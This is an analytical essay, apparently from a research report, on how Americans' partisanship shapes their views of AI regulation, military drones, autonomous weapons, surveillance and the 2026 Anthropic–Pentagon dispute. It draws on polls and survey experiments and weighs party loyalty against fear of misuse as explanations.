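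Trump's change of course in 2026 provides another test, because the party in power stayed the same. On 2 June he signed an order for voluntary government testing of the most capable models. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, had asked people about AI regulation in February and March, and it surveyed most of them again between 16 June and 19 July. If Democrats had been judging the policy rather than the party in power, fewer of them should have complained of too little regulation the second time. Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share rose slightly, from 77% to 80%, which could be due to chance. The test is weak because many people may not have heard of the order, and it required nothing of companies.

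Policy probably explains some of the Democrats' fall in confidence, but probably not the whole reversal. A survey experiment could separate the effect of policy from the effect of which party is in power.

### Agreement on wanting rules

Majorities of both parties want more AI regulation, and support is higher among Democrats whoever is president. In April 2023, under Biden, 82% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans told Fox News that federal regulation of AI was very or somewhat important. Under Trump, majorities of both parties said the government had done too little, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* and Agsten and Bruine de Bruin's *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), the latter based on an October survey of 2,980 people. Another October poll, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful,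 Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked simply whether there should be more or less regulation.

| Question | Date | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal regulation of AI is important (Fox News) | April 2023 | 82% | 71% |
| Government has done too little (Annenberg) | February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% |
| Protecting the public matters more than promoting innovation (Balara) | May 2026 | 83% | 77% |
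| Government has done too little (Annenberg) | June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% |
| Government is doing too little (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin) | October 2026 | 86% | 68% |
| There should be more regulation (Navigator Research) | October 2026 | 74% | 61% |

The questions differ too much to estimate the effect of which party is in power. Still, Democrats are more favourable to regulation than Republicans in every row, under both presidents, whereas the parties switched places on confidence in the government. The gap is widest when pollsters ask whether the government has done "too little", probably because the answer partly reflects opinion of Trump. Republicans have to criticise their own side to agree, yet by October about two-thirds of them did agree.

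Democrats and Republicans differ much more in their opinions of the two parties' leaders. In early 2026 Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than he had on eight issues. On regulating AI, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have done better. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, and Annenberg's press release contrasts it with gaps of 75 and 76 points on the economy, inflation and immigration. But the centre's full results, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), include a 66-point gap on prescription drug prices, and a one-point difference is not meaningful in a sample of 646 Democrats and 519 Republicans.

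In both parties, 22% thought Harris would have done about the same as Trump on AI, compared with 6% or 7% on immigration. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the public is "waiting to see what politicians will do". He may be right about the details of policy, but most people already know which politician they would trust when a pollster names two.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) left politicians out of the survey experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They ran it in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to strengthen safety or innovation, came from government authorities or technology firms, and applied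 nationally or internationally.

Safety mattered most to people, who chose a proposal about 12 percentage points more often when it aimed at safety instead of innovation. They also preferred government authorities to firms and international rules to national ones, but these preferences were only about a quarter as strong. Lundgren and Tallberg expected people on the left to favour government authorities more strongly than people on the right, but found only modest differences between them. Left-right ideology had little effect on the other choices either.

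Party may still make a difference in the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology by views on income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, so a Republican and a Democrat with similar economic views would count as the same. They also combined the answers from all seven countries. American respondents had no clear preference between national and international rules, but Balara's figures suggest that this average could hide opposing preferences in the two parties.

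The proposals also referred only to "government authorities", without naming a party or a leader. Respondents could choose the rules they liked without thinking about who would enforce them, and left and right largely agreed. Trust in government had no effect on whether people thought AI needed regulation, but people with more confidence in their government had a stronger preference for it, rather than technology firms, to write the rules. Lundgren and Tallberg did not plan this last comparison, so it is less secure than their main results, but it is close to the American pattern. If an election changes how much people trust the government, it could change whom they want to regulate AI without changing how much regulation they want.

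### How the agreement can break down

People who want more AI regulation may have very different rules in mind. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied what happened when American state legislators had to choose specific rules. They surveyed 129 legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and traced four debates over AI laws that passed between 2019 and 2022.

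Almost all of the legislators (96%) supported careful management of AI, and 65% thought it better to start regulating right away than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties disagreed about how firm the rules should be. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight or self-regulation by industry, and only 38% chose formal government regulation, compared with 67% of Democrats. Republicans were also about 31 points less willing to expand the government's AI staff and expertise. Only about 2% of the legislators contacted took part, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but these gaps are too large to be chance.

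Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can turn an AI bill into a partisan fight: how its sponsors describe the problem, how strict its requirements are, who lobbies for and against it, and which existing area of policy it falls into. The sponsors' description made a difference in Idaho in 2019, when a Republican legislator proposed a law on software that assesses defendants before trial. His bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem, so supporters dropped the requirement and argued for transparency instead. The Republican-dominated legislature then unanimously passed a law opening the software to public inspection.

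Illinois's rules on AI in hiring lost some Republican support as they became stricter. In 2019 legislators of both parties agreed that employers must tell job applicants when they use AI to analyse video interviews, and get their consent. Two years later an amendment required some of these employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires to the state. The amendment set no penalties, but a small group of Republicans voted against it.

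Democrats controlled Colorado's legislature in both 2021 and 2022, so the party in power can't explain why the debates over two bills in those years went differently. In 2021, ten insurance associations and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups took opposite sides on a bill about discrimination in insurance pricing, which passed on a party-line vote. The next year, a bill paused purchases of facial recognition by police and schools. Six academics spoke or wrote in its favour, the software's makers had few allies, and Republicans split. The facial recognition bill was arguably stricter, but it covered schools as well as police, and its supporters did not present it mainly as a bill about race.

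Jacobson and colleagues warn that early agreement may be a "pseudo-consensus". Both parties can vote for a requirement to notify people, Democrats because they see it as a first step and Republicans because they hope it will be the last. The same disagreement could underlie the high support for "more regulation" in national polls. Rivalry with China may also become divisive. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, cites a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially likely to want to keep the lead.

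None of these four debates depended on a change of government. AI policy can become partisan because the parties want different rules, and that division would remain whoever won the next election. The reversal in the Pew and Fox polls is a separate problem that could persist even if the parties agreed on every rule.

### Who should apply the rules

American voters disagree about who should oversee AI. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters wanted a careful approach to developing AI. When voters were asked who should oversee it, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

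Neither party has a settled advantage in public trust on AI. In December 2025, Navigator Research found that 23% of Americans trusted Democrats more to handle AI and 25% trusted Republicans more, while most trusted neither or didn't know. Two polls in September 2026 disagreed about which party was ahead. Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times and Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic lead. A Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) found that most voters thought neither the administration nor Congress took AI's risks seriously enough. When Navigator Research offered independent experts as an option in October, more people chose them than any other regulator.

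All of these polls predate the November 2026 elections. The next round could show whom people mean when they say they trust or distrust the government on AI. If they mean the president, a Democratic Congress should change their answers very little. If they mean the government as a whole, it should make Democrats more confident in 2027 and Republicans less.

For now, many people want more regulation from a government that they don't expect to regulate well. In February 2026, 74% of Democrats told Pew that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In Annenberg's survey, which began the same day as Pew's, 77% of Democrats said that the government had done too little. If both samples were representative, at least 51% of Democrats held both views, since the two figures add up to 151%. The corresponding figures for Republicans were 61% and 53%, so at least 14%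 held both. Someone may think AI companies need firm rules and still doubt that the current officials will write or enforce them. When Annenberg asked who should take the lead on regulating AI, 57% of Democrats chose the federal government, even with Trump in charge of it, compared with 48% of Republicans.

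## Drones and military AI when a president is named

The president and AI policy both changed in 2025, so polls can't fully separate their effects. In a survey experiment on drones or military AI, everyone considers the same weapon and target, but only some people learn which president is behind the policy.

### Tesler's experiment on targeted killing

In August 2012, three months before Obama's re-election, the political scientist Michael Tesler ran an experiment in a YouGov poll of 1,000 voters. He asked whether they supported killing suspected terrorists without trial, and told some of them that Obama had carried out such killings. Among white "racial liberals", 27% supported the policy when the question didn't mention Obama and 48% when it did, according to Salon's *Targeted killings* (2013).

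Tesler studies how attitudes to race affect opinions of policy, so he divided his respondents by those attitudes rather than by party. The *Online Appendix for Post-Racial or Most-Racial?* lists the four statements he uses to measure them. Two imply that Black Americans would do as well as white Americans if they made the effort, and the other two imply that discrimination and unfair treatment have held Black Americans back. White racial liberals are the white respondents who tend to reject the statements about effort and accept those about discrimination. Most of them probably liked Obama, whose approval rating in April 2009 was 70 points higher among racial liberals than among racial conservatives.

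Salon doesn't give the number of white racial liberals in the poll. If each group had 100, the margin of error on the 21-point rise would be about 13 points, so the true effect would probably be between 8 and 34 points. Support also rose among African Americans, but Tesler had only 60 of them in each group, which makes the margin of error up to 18 points. He told Salon he was "not at all confident" about the exact size of the difference.

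A researcher who compares enough subgroups will eventually find a large difference in one of them by luck. That is less likely here because Joan Walsh, who wrote the Salon article, already suspected that Obama's supporters were backing the killings for his sake, and Tesler added the questions after she asked him about it. The article is good evidence that Obama's name raised support among people who liked him, but weak evidence of how much, since it lacks the full tables that other researchers would need to check the result.

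The 21 points also don't measure the effect of which party is in power, because Tesler didn't include a version of the question with a Republican president. Some people who didn't hear Obama's name had probably guessed whose policy it was, since The New York Times had revealed his "kill list" of suspected terrorists shortly before. The experiment may therefore understate how much it matters to know who is in charge.

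White racial conservatives were more supportive of the killings overall, and Obama's name made no difference to them. It did make a difference on other subjects, such as health care reform. Tesler had found that white voters were less likely to support reform under Obama than under Bill Clinton, and that racial conservatives were the least likely to support it.

### Why Republicans kept supporting Obama's drone strikes

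Obama carried out many of these killings with drones, and Republicans supported the strikes more than Democrats did. In a 2012 Pew poll quoted by Salon, 74% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats supported them. The Pew Research Center's *Public Continues to Back U.S. Drone Attacks* reports figures of 74% and 52% for May 2015. Other pollsters found more support among the whole public than Pew did. CNAS (2016), a defence think tank, cites two polls from February 2013, one by Gallup with 65% in favour and one by Fairleigh Dickinson University with 75%.

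People who oppose a president may turn against one of his policies because their party's leaders attack it, or because they fear how he will use it. Neither gave Republicans much reason to oppose drone strikes. Bush had used them before Obama, and most Republican leaders continued to support them. The targets were suspected terrorists in countries such as Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, so ordinary Republicans had no cause to worry that Obama would use drones against them. They had more cause to worry about NSA surveillance, and Republicans did turn against that under Obama.

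Democrats may still have supported the strikes more because Obama was ordering them. Pollsters first asked about drone strikes in 2011, according to the political scientist Sarah Kreps in Good Authority, so no polls show whether Democrats supported them less under Bush.

In early 2012, 77% of liberal Democrats approved of the Obama administration's use of drones to kill terrorists, according to a Washington Post and ABC News poll that Salon quotes. In 2015, Pew asked about strikes by "the U.S." against extremists, and 48% of liberal Democrats approved. If the earlier question mentioned Obama's administration, as Salon's summary suggests, his name could account for part of the difference, but so could three years of news about civilian deaths or the change from "terrorists" to "extremists".

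Support for drone strikes can depend heavily on how a question describes them. In an experiment by Kreps, about 52% of people supported the strikes when she described them much as pollsters usually do. Support fell to between 27% and 29% when she raised doubts about whether the targets were combatants and whether civilians would be harmed. Doubts about whether the strikes were legally authorised had no clear effect. In a 2013 Huffington Post and YouGov poll, 56% favoured using drones against "high-level terrorist leaders", but only 13% favoured using them against anyone suspected of being associated with a terrorist group.

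### Strikes on suspected drug traffickers under Trump

In September 2025 the US military began destroying boats it suspected of carrying drugs from South America. By 10 December the strikes had killed 87 people, according to Reuters (2025). In November, Ipsos (2025) asked 1,200 adults for Reuters whether they supported killing suspected traffickers abroad "without judicial process", and whether they supported using drones, airstrikes or missiles against cartels in Mexico without the Mexican government's permission. Among Republicans, 58% supported each policy. Among Democrats, 8% supported the killings and 12% supported the strikes in Mexico.

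Ipsos didn't mention Trump in these two questions. But the questionnaire began with questions about his performance as president, including on the economy, immigration and crime, so respondents had already been thinking about him when they reached the ones about the cartels.

For four questions, the table compares these answers with Pew's 2015 poll, taken under Obama, and calculates an apparent control effect. It includes a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, reported in the Washington Free Beacon's *Over 70 Percent of Americans Back Trump's Strikes on Drug-Smuggling Boats*, which found that a majority of Democrats favoured the strikes.

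| Question under Trump, 2025 | Republicans in favour | Democrats in favour | Apparent control effect, compared with Pew in 2015 (Republicans 74%, Democrats 52%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying boats that smuggle drugs (Harvard CAPS/Harris) | 89% | 56% | 5.5 |
| Drones, airstrikes or missiles against cartels in Mexico without its permission (Ipsos) | 58% | 12% | 12 |
| Killing suspected traffickers abroad without judicial process (Ipsos) | 58% | 8% | 14 |
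| Boat strikes without approval from a judge or court (Reuters) | 67% | 9% | 18 |

None of the results in the last column is reliable. In three of the four rows, Republicans are less supportive under Trump than under Obama, the opposite of what party control should produce, but they were judging a different policy. A Republican who wanted Obama to kill members of al-Qaeda may not want Trump to kill drug smugglers or bomb a neighbouring country without its consent.

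The two questions about boats show how much the wording matters. The Harris pollsters apparently assumed the boats were smuggling drugs, while Reuters/Ipsos asked about strikes without a court's approval. Support was 22 points lower among Republicans and 47 points lower among Democrats in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. Some of that may reflect the extra weeks of news, since the military had destroyed only a handful of boats when the Harris poll came out. Whatever the cause, the 25-point difference between the two drops is enough to shift the apparent control effect by 12.5 points, as large as most of the effects in the surveillance polls.

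There is therefore too little data for a real before-and-after comparison, and the boat strikes have so far happened under only one president. Researchers could run an experiment like Tesler's without waiting for an election.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disputed who controls how the military uses AI, including in weapons. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, the US defence department. It would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and fire on targets without a human decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to lift these restrictions. On 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it "cannot in good conscience accede", as O'Brien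 and Toropin (2026) reported in *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards as dispute nears deadline*.

In March Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain under two laws, and the company sued. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety and blocked Trump's ban on government use of its products (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority thought it reasonable to worry that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had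 not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

All the polls on the dispute date from its first weeks. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports its poll of 1,976 adults on 25 February, just before Anthropic's refusal. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, commissioned that poll. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports its poll of 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March and mentions no outside sponsor.

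| Statement or position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human should always make the final decision to use lethal force (Morning Consult) | 81% | 81% | 0 |
| Technology companies have a responsibility to limit how their products are used (Morning Consult) | 73% | 65% | 8 |
| AI companies should be allowed to ban uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons (Morning Consult) | 58% | 43% | 15 |
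| Penalising Anthropic is government overreach (Morning Consult, only people aware of the dispute) | 57% | 39% | 18 |
| Oppose using emergency laws to make AI companies comply (Morning Consult) | 57% | 29% | 28 |
| Side with Anthropic rather than Hegseth (Change Research) | 78% | 14% | 64 |

Democrats and Republicans agree completely that a human should make the decision to kill. They disagree more as the questions get closer to the dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration, and most when the pollster mentions Hegseth, as one would expect if people were using the administration's position to work out which side their party is on.

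The 18-point gap over the penalty is the least certain of Morning Consult's figures, because it covers only people who knew about the dispute. More than half of all respondents had heard little or nothing about it. If about 300 people in each party knew enough to answer, the margin of error on the gap is around 8 points, so the true gap may be no larger than the 15-point gap over specific restrictions. People who follow the news are also more likely to know which side the president is on and often have stronger party loyalties, so the gap among all adults could well be smaller. In its press release, ITIF doesn't mention that the question covered only people who knew about the dispute, and gives the result as the opinion of "Americans".

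The 28-point gap over emergency laws doesn't have this problem, since Morning Consult reports it for all adults. Among Republicans, 54% supported using such laws and 29% opposed it, although 65% had agreed that companies have a responsibility to set limits. Many Republicans must think that companies should restrict their products but that the government may overrule those restrictions.

Someone could hold that view under any president. Republicans are also more likely than Democrats to favour developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons (35% compared with 16%). The more specific questions introduced weapons and surveillance as well as the administration, and either those topics or the mention of the administration could have widened the gap. Morning Consult didn't vary the wording at random, so its poll can't separate the two effects.

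Change Research's 64-point gap has the same weakness. Its interviewers told voters that Anthropic's rules were meant to prevent misuse, and that Hegseth believed AI companies had a duty to support national defence without conditions. Voters could therefore respond to the two arguments as well as to the mention of a member of Trump's cabinet. Change Research also ran the poll after the government had punished Anthropic, and after Trump and Hegseth had publicly accused the company of endangering American lives.

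Some of the Trump voters in the poll gave reasons unrelated to Trump. Several argued that a company which accepts a government contract can't dictate how the government uses the product. One compared Anthropic to a fork manufacturer that forbids its customers to eat with their right hand. Pollsters could test such a reason by asking whether the same voter would apply it to a Democratic defence secretary and a company that conservatives like, but none in this group did.

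The question about Hegseth probably exaggerates how much Republicans dislike Anthropic. The company's Axios Harris reputation ratings showed a 1-point party gap two months after the Pentagon blacklisted it. A reputation score isn't a percentage of people, so the 1 point and the 64 points aren't directly comparable. But if most Republicans had turned against the company itself, its reputation among them should have suffered more. They seem to have sided with Hegseth mainly because the pollster made them choose.

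Two advocacy groups also published polls that month. *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War*, from Demand Progress (2026), reports a survey of 1,251 likely voters by the firm Data for Progress. It found that 66% of voters, including 52% of Republicans, thought the government should not be able to force AI companies to give it unrestricted access for analysing Americans' personal data. Only 53% of all voters objected to compulsion for military operations. Demand Progress campaigns against surveillance, so the wording should be treated with some caution. Even so, a majority of Republicans rejected a power that their own party's administration wanted. They may have been thinking about what this president or the next could do with their own data.

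Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, commissioned the other poll from Morning Consult. In *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*, Rocco (2026) reports that 75% of 2,200 adults wanted meaningful human judgment in decisions about lethal force. That is close to the 79% in ITIF's poll, but Rocco gives no figures by party.

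### A treaty against autonomous weapons

Before the dispute, most Democrats and most Republicans supported a much stricter limit than Anthropic's. In a survey of 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025, 77% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans wanted the United States to work towards a treaty banning the development of lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation ran the survey and published the results in *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

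The researchers first gave people a briefing and arguments from both sides, which experts on each side had reviewed. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including the argument that enemies might gain an advantage, while between 74% and 81% found the arguments in favour convincing. The parties may have ended up so close because respondents had seen these arguments, whereas people answering an ordinary poll may have only a party cue to go on. The result shows what people think after hearing a balanced debate, but most voters will not hear about a treaty that way.

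Overall support was higher in March 2024, under Biden (81%), than in 2025 (74%). The effect of party control can't be calculated without party figures for 2024, but the near-tie between the parties in 2025 makes a large effect unlikely. Like other checks on the government, a treaty should be more popular with the party out of power. If the change of president had shifted each party's support by 10 points in the expected direction, Republicans would have been 18 points more favourable than Democrats under Biden. That would be surprising, because Republicans are much more favourable to military AI in other polls.

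In 2026, in the fifth week of a conflict with Iran, a Fox News poll found that 52% of Republicans and 27% of Democrats were comfortable with the military using autonomous weapons. Republicans may have warmed to the weapons because a president from their party was fighting a war, or because of the quarrel with Anthropic. It is also possible that their opinions had not changed since the Maryland survey, in which case at least 27% of Republicans would be comfortable with autonomous weapons and also want a treaty to ban them. They may think the United States needs such weapons as long as its enemies can build them, but would prefer that nobody could.

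## Party loyalty or fear of misuse as the cause

When the presidency changed hands, the two parties' supporters switched positions on NSA surveillance and on confidence in AI regulation. Party loyalty could explain this if people want to agree with their party and judge the evidence in its favour. Fear of misuse could also explain it if people expect the other party to abuse powers they would trust their own party with. The polls fit both explanations. Experiments can better distinguish them, although most of the useful ones are about ballot measures, the economy or democratic norms.

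### How party loyalty changes an opinion

Partisan motivated reasoning starts when a person learns which party is behind a policy. Suppose a Republican learns that a Republican president runs an AI surveillance programme. She wants to think well of it because her party runs it. She then reads one report that the programme stopped an attack and another that officials used it to spy on journalists. She believes the first report and looks for faults in the second. A Democrat who reads the same reports does the opposite, and both would switch if a Democrat became president.

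Party loyalty can also shape people's opinions without distorting how they weigh evidence, since someone may back whatever her party backs and never look at the evidence. An experiment that tests only how people weigh evidence would miss this effect.

Bolsen, Druckman and Cook (2013), in *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, tested how party cues affected support for an American energy law. In a trial run, people had not associated the law with either party, so the cues provided new information. Different groups of respondents read that the law had the support of their own party, the other party, both parties, or some members of each. Another group read about no endorsement. The researchers also told some people that they would have to justify their answers, to give them a reason to form an accurate opinion.

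Party endorsements slanted people's opinions of the law, and respondents turned against it when the other party endorsed it. The slant was weaker among people who expected to have to justify their opinions. It was also weaker when some but not all members of each party supported the law, but not when both parties supported it unanimously. Bolsen and colleagues suggest that visible disagreement makes people think harder, but they accept that a mixed endorsement may simply produce more moderate opinions.

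Turning against a law because the other party likes it can be sensible. A Republican who usually dislikes Democratic laws can reasonably guess that she will dislike this one. Such reasoning makes it harder to explain the effect of having to justify an answer, because an endorsement is equally informative whether or not anyone asks for reasons. Still, someone who has to give reasons may read the details more closely and rely less on the endorsement. A study by Bullock, which Bolsen and colleagues cite, found that substantial policy information generally affected partisans at least as much as party cues did.

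### Democratic hypocrisy

Democratic hypocrisy means approving breaches of democratic norms more when one's own party is in power. Simonovits, McCoy and Littvay (2022), in *Democratic Hypocrisy and Out-Group Threat*, measured it with hypothetical scenarios, so that answers would depend less on who was actually president. Americans were more supportive of policies that weaken democratic norms when they imagined their own party in power. In an early version of the paper, *Democratic Hypocrisy* (2020), the pattern held in both parties, although Republicans approved of such policies more than Democrats did, whichever party was in power.

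The effect was larger among strong partisans and among people who felt threatened by the other party. The first result supports the loyalty explanation, since strong partisans have more loyalty to act on. The second fits fear of misuse at least as well as loyalty, because people who think their opponents are dangerous have a reason to let their own side bend the rules to keep them out of power.

In *It's Not Just Trump* (2024), the same three researchers, Littvay, McCoy and Simonovits, compared answers under real presidents. They surveyed 1,559 Americans in August 2020, under Trump, and 1,058 in December 2021, under Biden, about sixteen changes to democratic norms, ranging from enlarging the Supreme Court to banning protests and ignoring court rulings. Between the surveys, average support fell by 13.6 points among Republicans and rose by 10.6 points among Democrats. Averaged across the two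 parties, support was 12.1 points higher when respondents' own party held the presidency. Averaged over the two surveys, Republicans were only 3 points more supportive than Democrats.

The control effect was much larger for governing by executive order, at 33 points. Republican support fell from 71% under Trump to 27% under Biden, while Democratic support rose from about 30% to 52% (Dolan 2025, *Americans more tolerant of anti-democratic actions*). Biden and Trump both set much of their AI policy by executive order, so some people may object to an AI rule because of how the other party's president made it. A majority rejected every one of the sixteen items except governing by executive order, so most respondents were not ready to give up democratic norms altogether.

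One item showed the opposite pattern. After Trump lost the presidency, Republicans became more willing to accept candidates who reject election results. Rejecting a result helps the side that lost, so people may care more about which party gains from a breach than about which party is in power.

Littvay and colleagues also used AmericasBarometer surveys, which asked between 2006 and 2021 whether a president could ever be justified in shutting down Congress. People whose party held the presidency were 15.8 points more likely to say yes. They estimated that the difference was larger when the other party controlled at least one chamber of Congress.

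| Control of the presidency and Congress | President's party: shutting down Congress can be justified | Other party: shutting down Congress can be justified | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One party controls both | 21.8% | 11.8% | 10.0 |
| Divided government | 35.3% | 8.7% | 26.6 |

Most of the increase came from the president's own supporters. They have more to gain from shutting down Congress under divided government, since otherwise their own party runs it. But the estimate is fragile because the question appeared in only seven surveys, three of them under divided government. Republican approval was highest late in Trump's first term, when Democrats held the House, and that one survey may account for much of the difference. Another survey under divided government would help check the estimate.

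*Partisan or Principled?* (Teas, 2025) reports two experiments that randomly varied which party gained from a breach of democratic norms. Petrova (2026) describes them in *Both Democrats and Republicans justify undemocratic actions that help their party*. In the first, 980 people read invented news stories in which an official cut the time allowed for postal voting, ignored warnings about hacked voting machines, or vetoed a popular bill from the other party. In the second, 1,372 people each read one story, such as one about a governor whose funding cuts closed polling places, or a president who barred a political group's members from office by designating the group as terrorists. The breach helped the reader's party, hurt it, or had no stated effect on it.

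Members of both parties objected less when their own side gained. In the first experiment, Republicans responded more strongly to their side's advantage than Democrats did, and they were more tolerant of limits on postal voting even when their party gained nothing. Neither difference appeared in the second experiment. Teas thinks Republicans responded this way to postal voting because political leaders had attacked it for years.

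Fear of misuse can't easily explain these results. The readers already knew that the official had broken a norm and which party it helped, so they didn't have to estimate how likely misuse was. But they may not have been reasoning badly, since anyone who wants their party to win has an ordinary reason to mind a breach less when it helps that party. In the first experiment, Republicans rated the breaches that helped them as fair, but not as more democratic. They seem to have understood what they were approving, which suggests that they were loyal to their party without distorting the facts much.

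People who abandon a norm in this way often support it in general terms. The Democracy Fund surveyed Americans repeatedly between 2017 and 2022. Among Trump and Biden supporters who rejected a "strong leader" unconstrained by Congress and elections, a solid majority would still let their preferred president act without explicit constitutional authority in several situations. All of these results depend on what people tell researchers, and Stanley (2026) points out in *Democratic hypocrisy in practice* that such studies leave open whether people would behave the same way.

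### Fear of misuse as a rule

A person can change sides with the presidency and be completely unbiased. Suppose she accepts a government power whenever

benefit > probability of misuse × harm from misuse

A Democrat might value an AI surveillance programme at 10 and put the harm from misuse at 100 on the same scale. Under a Democratic president, she thinks the probability of misuse is 5%. The expected harm is 0.05 × 100 = 5, which is less than 10, so she supports the programme. Under a Republican, she thinks the probability is 20%. The expected harm is 20, so she opposes it. Her values are the same in both cases, and she opposes the programme whenever she thinks the probability of misuse is above 10%.

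A Democrat and a Republican could each expect more misuse under a president from the other party, and both could be right. Each may be thinking of officials spying on members of their own party, which is more likely when the other party holds the presidency.

Whether a person changes sides depends on how serious she thinks misuse would be. The table holds the benefit at 10 and the probabilities at 5% and 20%.

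| Harm from misuse | Expected harm under own party | Expected harm under the other party | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 4 | Supports the power under both |
| 100 | 5 | 20 | Supports it only under own party |
| 300 | 15 | 60 | Opposes it under both |

With these numbers, people who estimate the harm at between 50 and 200 change sides. If they make up a quarter of each party, the control effect is 25 points, the same as in the NSA polls of 2006 and 2013. Republicans had little to fear from drone strikes abroad, so they would belong in the first row, which fits their steady support for the strikes under Obama.

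The rule also explains why people want stronger checks when their party is out of power. Suppose a warrant requirement would halve the probability of misuse but slow the programme, a loss of 5. For the person who puts the harm at 100, the requirement prevents an expected harm of 2.5 under her own party and 10 under the other. She should want it only when her party is out of power, so the control effect on support for the requirement is negative.

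The benefit people expect from AI regulation may also change with the president. A Democrat who expects Trump's officials to write weak rules may value a regulator at 4 instead of 10, and at that value even a 5% probability of misuse is enough to make her oppose it. She is then reacting to the weak rules she expects as much as to the danger of misuse. This could help explain why confidence in AI regulation reversed about as strongly as views of surveillance.

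### Why the same polls fit both explanations

Republicans motivated by party loyalty give the same answers as those motivated by fear of misuse. Both groups support surveillance more under a Republican president and want stronger checks under a Democratic one. Either motive should also produce larger effects among strong partisans, who tend to like their own side more and trust the other side less.

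Asking people how likely they think misuse is doesn't solve the problem, since a loyal partisan may raise her estimate to justify her dislike of the president. Their responses to new evidence are not conclusive either. Suppose an inspector reports that officials have searched a surveillance database improperly, and everyone agrees that such a report is twice as likely if officials are abusing their power as if they aren't. Under Bayes' rule, everyone should then double the odds they give to misuse. This raises the probability from 20% to 33% for an opponent of the president, but only from 5% to 9.5% for a supporter.

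The supporter's expected harm is now 9.5, below the benefit of 10, so she continues to support the programme. She gave the report exactly the weight it deserved, though to an opponent she seems to be ignoring proof of abuse. She could still be biased if loyalty produced her original estimate of 5%, but no one can tell from her response to the report whether it did.

Some changes would affect loyal and fearful people differently.

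| Change | If party loyalty is the cause | If fear of misuse is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| A president appoints a less trusted official to run a programme | Support hardly changes | Support falls |
| A new law makes a power harder to abuse | The control effect stays about the same | The control effect shrinks |
| The presidency changes party, but the president has no say over the power | Support changes | Support hardly changes |
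| People learn which party supports a policy before they see the evidence, and not after | The party cue has a larger effect | The party cue has the same effect |

The evidence for the first and third rows points in opposite directions. House Democrats turned against extending Section 702 after Trump chose Pulte, which suggests fear of misuse, although some were also bargaining. But in the Maryland surveys, people's views on sharing genetic data with the police changed with the president. This suggests party loyalty, because the president controls few police forces. Both causes probably contribute, and their relative importance may differ between voters and politicians.

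### Whether the order of information matters

*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) tested the prediction in the last row of the table. An unbiased person should reach the same conclusion from the same information in any order, because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a number for each piece of evidence. For example, someone might start out thinking a proposal is equally likely to be good or bad, which puts the odds that it is good at 1. If her party's endorsement triples the odds and a good argument against the proposal halves them, she ends at 1 × 3 × ½ = 1.5, or a 60% chance that the proposal is good, whichever she hears first.

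A biased person who hears her party's endorsement first may ignore the argument against the party's position. If she does, she ends up 75% confident in that position (odds of 3 to 1). If she hears the argument before she knows where her party stands, she has no reason to ignore it and ends up 60% confident. The endorsement therefore has more effect when it comes first, and the size of that difference measures the bias.

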